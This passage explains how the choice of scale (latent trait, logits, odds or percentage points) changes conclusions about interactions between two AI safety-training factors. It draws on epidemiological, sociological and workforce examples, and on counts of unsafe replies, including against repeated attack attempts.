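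According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, Michell claims that no psychological data have yet been shown to satisfy more than the simplest of these conditions. He also asks for statistical tests sensitive enough to distinguish a quantitative attribute from one that is only ordered.

*The monotonic linear model* (2024) presents a statistical test for the related question of whether, and to what extent, an interaction between two factors is removable. The hypothesis is that the factors have additive effects on the theoretical quantity and that the measured outcome rises with this quantity along some unknown curve. According to the article, Loftus's argument has had limited influence because no such test was available.

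In a 2 × 2 safety experiment, the data have to show a reversal too large to be noise. The rates of 40%, 50%, 55% and 50% from an earlier example contain a crossover, because A adds 10 points without B and subtracts 5 with it. With 400 independent replies per model, each effect has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain is nearly three standard errors from zero, but the loss is only 1.4, so the crossover could be due to chance. Variation between training runs would weaken the evidence further. A test that doesn't reject additivity leaves open both additive effects and interactions of either sign.

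A more practical way to choose a scale is to check which one makes the effects of combined factors predictable. Additivity in θ predicts that the fourth model in the running example will be at 4, and additivity in odds predicts 2.6. If a laboratory trained models with many pairs of factors and the θ prediction usually came close, it would have a reason to use θ, whatever the answer to Michell. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, agree that results generalise more easily on a scale without interactions, but they warn against removing interactions by using a scale that nobody can interpret. A cube root might remove an interaction, but it is hard to interpret unless the original outcome was a volume.

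### Counting unsafe replies

A developer may not care about the trait at all. The expected harm from a deployed model depends on how many unsafe replies it gives and how bad they are. Suppose users send 10,000 requests like the prompts of difficulty −1 in the running example:

| Training | Expected unsafe replies | Prevented by adding A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2,689 | |
| A only | 474 | 2,215 |
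| B only | 474 | |
| Both | 67 | 407 |

Factor A moves θ by 2 with or without B, but it prevents 2,215 unsafe replies without B and only 407 with it. If A is expensive, the figure that matters to a developer who already has B is 407.

Epidemiologists have long made this argument about disease. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives the example of a drug that raises the recovery rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one gene variant and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The drug multiplies the chance of recovery by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction in ratios. But 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Only the interaction in rate differences shows that, if there are only 100 doses, they should go to the second group.

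The tutorial also gives real figures for lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The interaction is positive in percentage points, at about +3.0, but negative in ratios, because the combined risk is 41 times the baseline, less than the roughly 52 times that multiplying the separate ratios would give. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although someone going by the ratios would choose the opposite order.

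Berrington de González and Cox use the same scale for a different policy question, whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. In another study of lung cancer, smokers had 21.7 times the baseline risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times and people with both exposures 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate risks would give 221, and adding the two excess risks to the baseline would give 30.9. The data were consistent with additive risks, which means that smoking adds roughly the same number of cancers whether or not people were exposed to asbestos, so the case for a special programme was weak.

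However, a benchmark's raw rate of unsafe replies is a poor guide to how many unsafe replies a model will give in deployment, because benchmarks over-represent the requests their creators found interesting. The raw rate also counts a recipe for a nerve agent the same as an insult, although the recipe does more harm. The calculation needs rates for the requests that users send, weighted by harm. An item response model can help produce those rates if the calibrated prompts resemble those requests.

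### The sociologists' dispute over logit coefficients

Sociologists have argued about the same choice for logistic regression, where the coefficient on the product of two variables measures the interaction in logits. In 2018 the editors of the *American Sociological Review* told contributors not to draw conclusions about interactions from this coefficient, and wrote that "the case is closed". The reasoning, as the sociologist Trent Mize gives it, is that an outcome has a natural metric, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability.

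*Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, a set of course notes, disagrees with the editors' blanket rule and illustrates its consequences with data on whether police searched the vehicle in 563,089 San Francisco traffic stops. Police searched Black drivers' vehicles more often than other drivers', by 10.4 percentage points among men and 4.4 among women, a difference of 6.0 points. A logistic regression fitted to these data with no product term has zero interaction in logits by construction, but its fitted probabilities still showed an interaction of 4.8 points, with an extremely small p-value.

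As in the running example, equal effects in logits become unequal effects in percentage points, so a large enough sample will almost always show an interaction in probabilities. But the 6-point difference describes how many vehicles the police searched, and a logit coefficient doesn't show that difference.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, observe that psychologists tend to read the logit coefficient by default and that sociologists and economists prefer probabilities, and they don't think a discipline's habits should decide. Their simulated example is a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations:

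| | Quit without mentoring | Quit with mentoring | Reduction in points | Reduction in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | 4.5% | 1.1% | 3.4 | 1.46 |
| On-site staff | 46.0% | 32.1% | 13.9 | 0.59 |

The simulation is set in a pandemic, when working on site makes people much more likely to quit. If the company wants to keep as many staff as possible now, it should mentor those on site. Once the pandemic ends, on-site staff will no longer be so close to quitting. If the effects on the underlying dissatisfaction stay the same, mentoring remote staff might then do more good.

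For developers too, percentage points suit a decision about the requests a model receives now. The latent scale is more useful when the requests will change, provided that the factors' effects on θ carry over to the new requests. Von Hippel and Schuetze advise checking for the interaction in both probabilities and log odds. They expect the two checks to agree if all the rates lie between about 20% and 80%.

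### When saturation is the finding

"Redundant" can mean that two training methods teach a model the same thing, or that the second has few unsafe replies left to prevent. If A and B taught exactly the same thing, the model with both would stay at θ = 2. The table compares the raw interactions in that case with those in the running example:

| Difficulty of the prompts | Same lesson (0, 2, 2, 2) | Independent effects (0, 2, 2, 4) |
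|---|---|---|
| −1 | −22 points | −18 points |
| 2 | −38 points | 0 |
| 4 | −10 points | +28 points |

The two cases look almost alike on easy prompts, and for some decisions the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the easy prompts represent what users send, and the developer is deciding whether A is worth adding to B. Saturation is then the relevant result, because B has already prevented most of the harm that A could have prevented, and changing the scale doesn't make A more valuable on those prompts.

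A developer who concludes from saturation that A and B act on the same part of a model's behaviour, or that A can be dropped for all purposes, is mistaking an artefact for a real effect. Saturation is also an artefact if the limit comes from the judge's errors, because users of the deployed model don't experience that limit.

Attackers complicate the case for probabilities, because they can try again. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests of difficulty −1 and needs only one unsafe reply. If the attempts are independent, the chances that a model withstands the attack are:

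| | Neither factor | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 73.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | −18 points |
| 100 requests | almost 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 51% | +50 points |

Both rows give probabilities for the same four models and prompts. For ordinary users, either factor alone provides most of the benefit, but against a persistent attacker neither helps much without the other. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, so the true figure for 100 requests would lie between the two rows. A developer who prefers probabilities therefore still has to specify which event they refer to.

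Whether A has any effect once B is present doesn't depend on the units. On prompts of difficulty 4, the model with both factors would reply safely 11.9% of the time if the factors were fully redundant and 50% if their effects were independent. A higher rate than with B alone shows that A still has an effect, on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The units matter when the rate falls between 11.9% and 50%. If the model with both factors were at θ = 3, the interaction would be −1 in θ but +6.3 in safe replies per unsafe reply, and the developer would have to choose one of these scales before calling the factors partly redundant.
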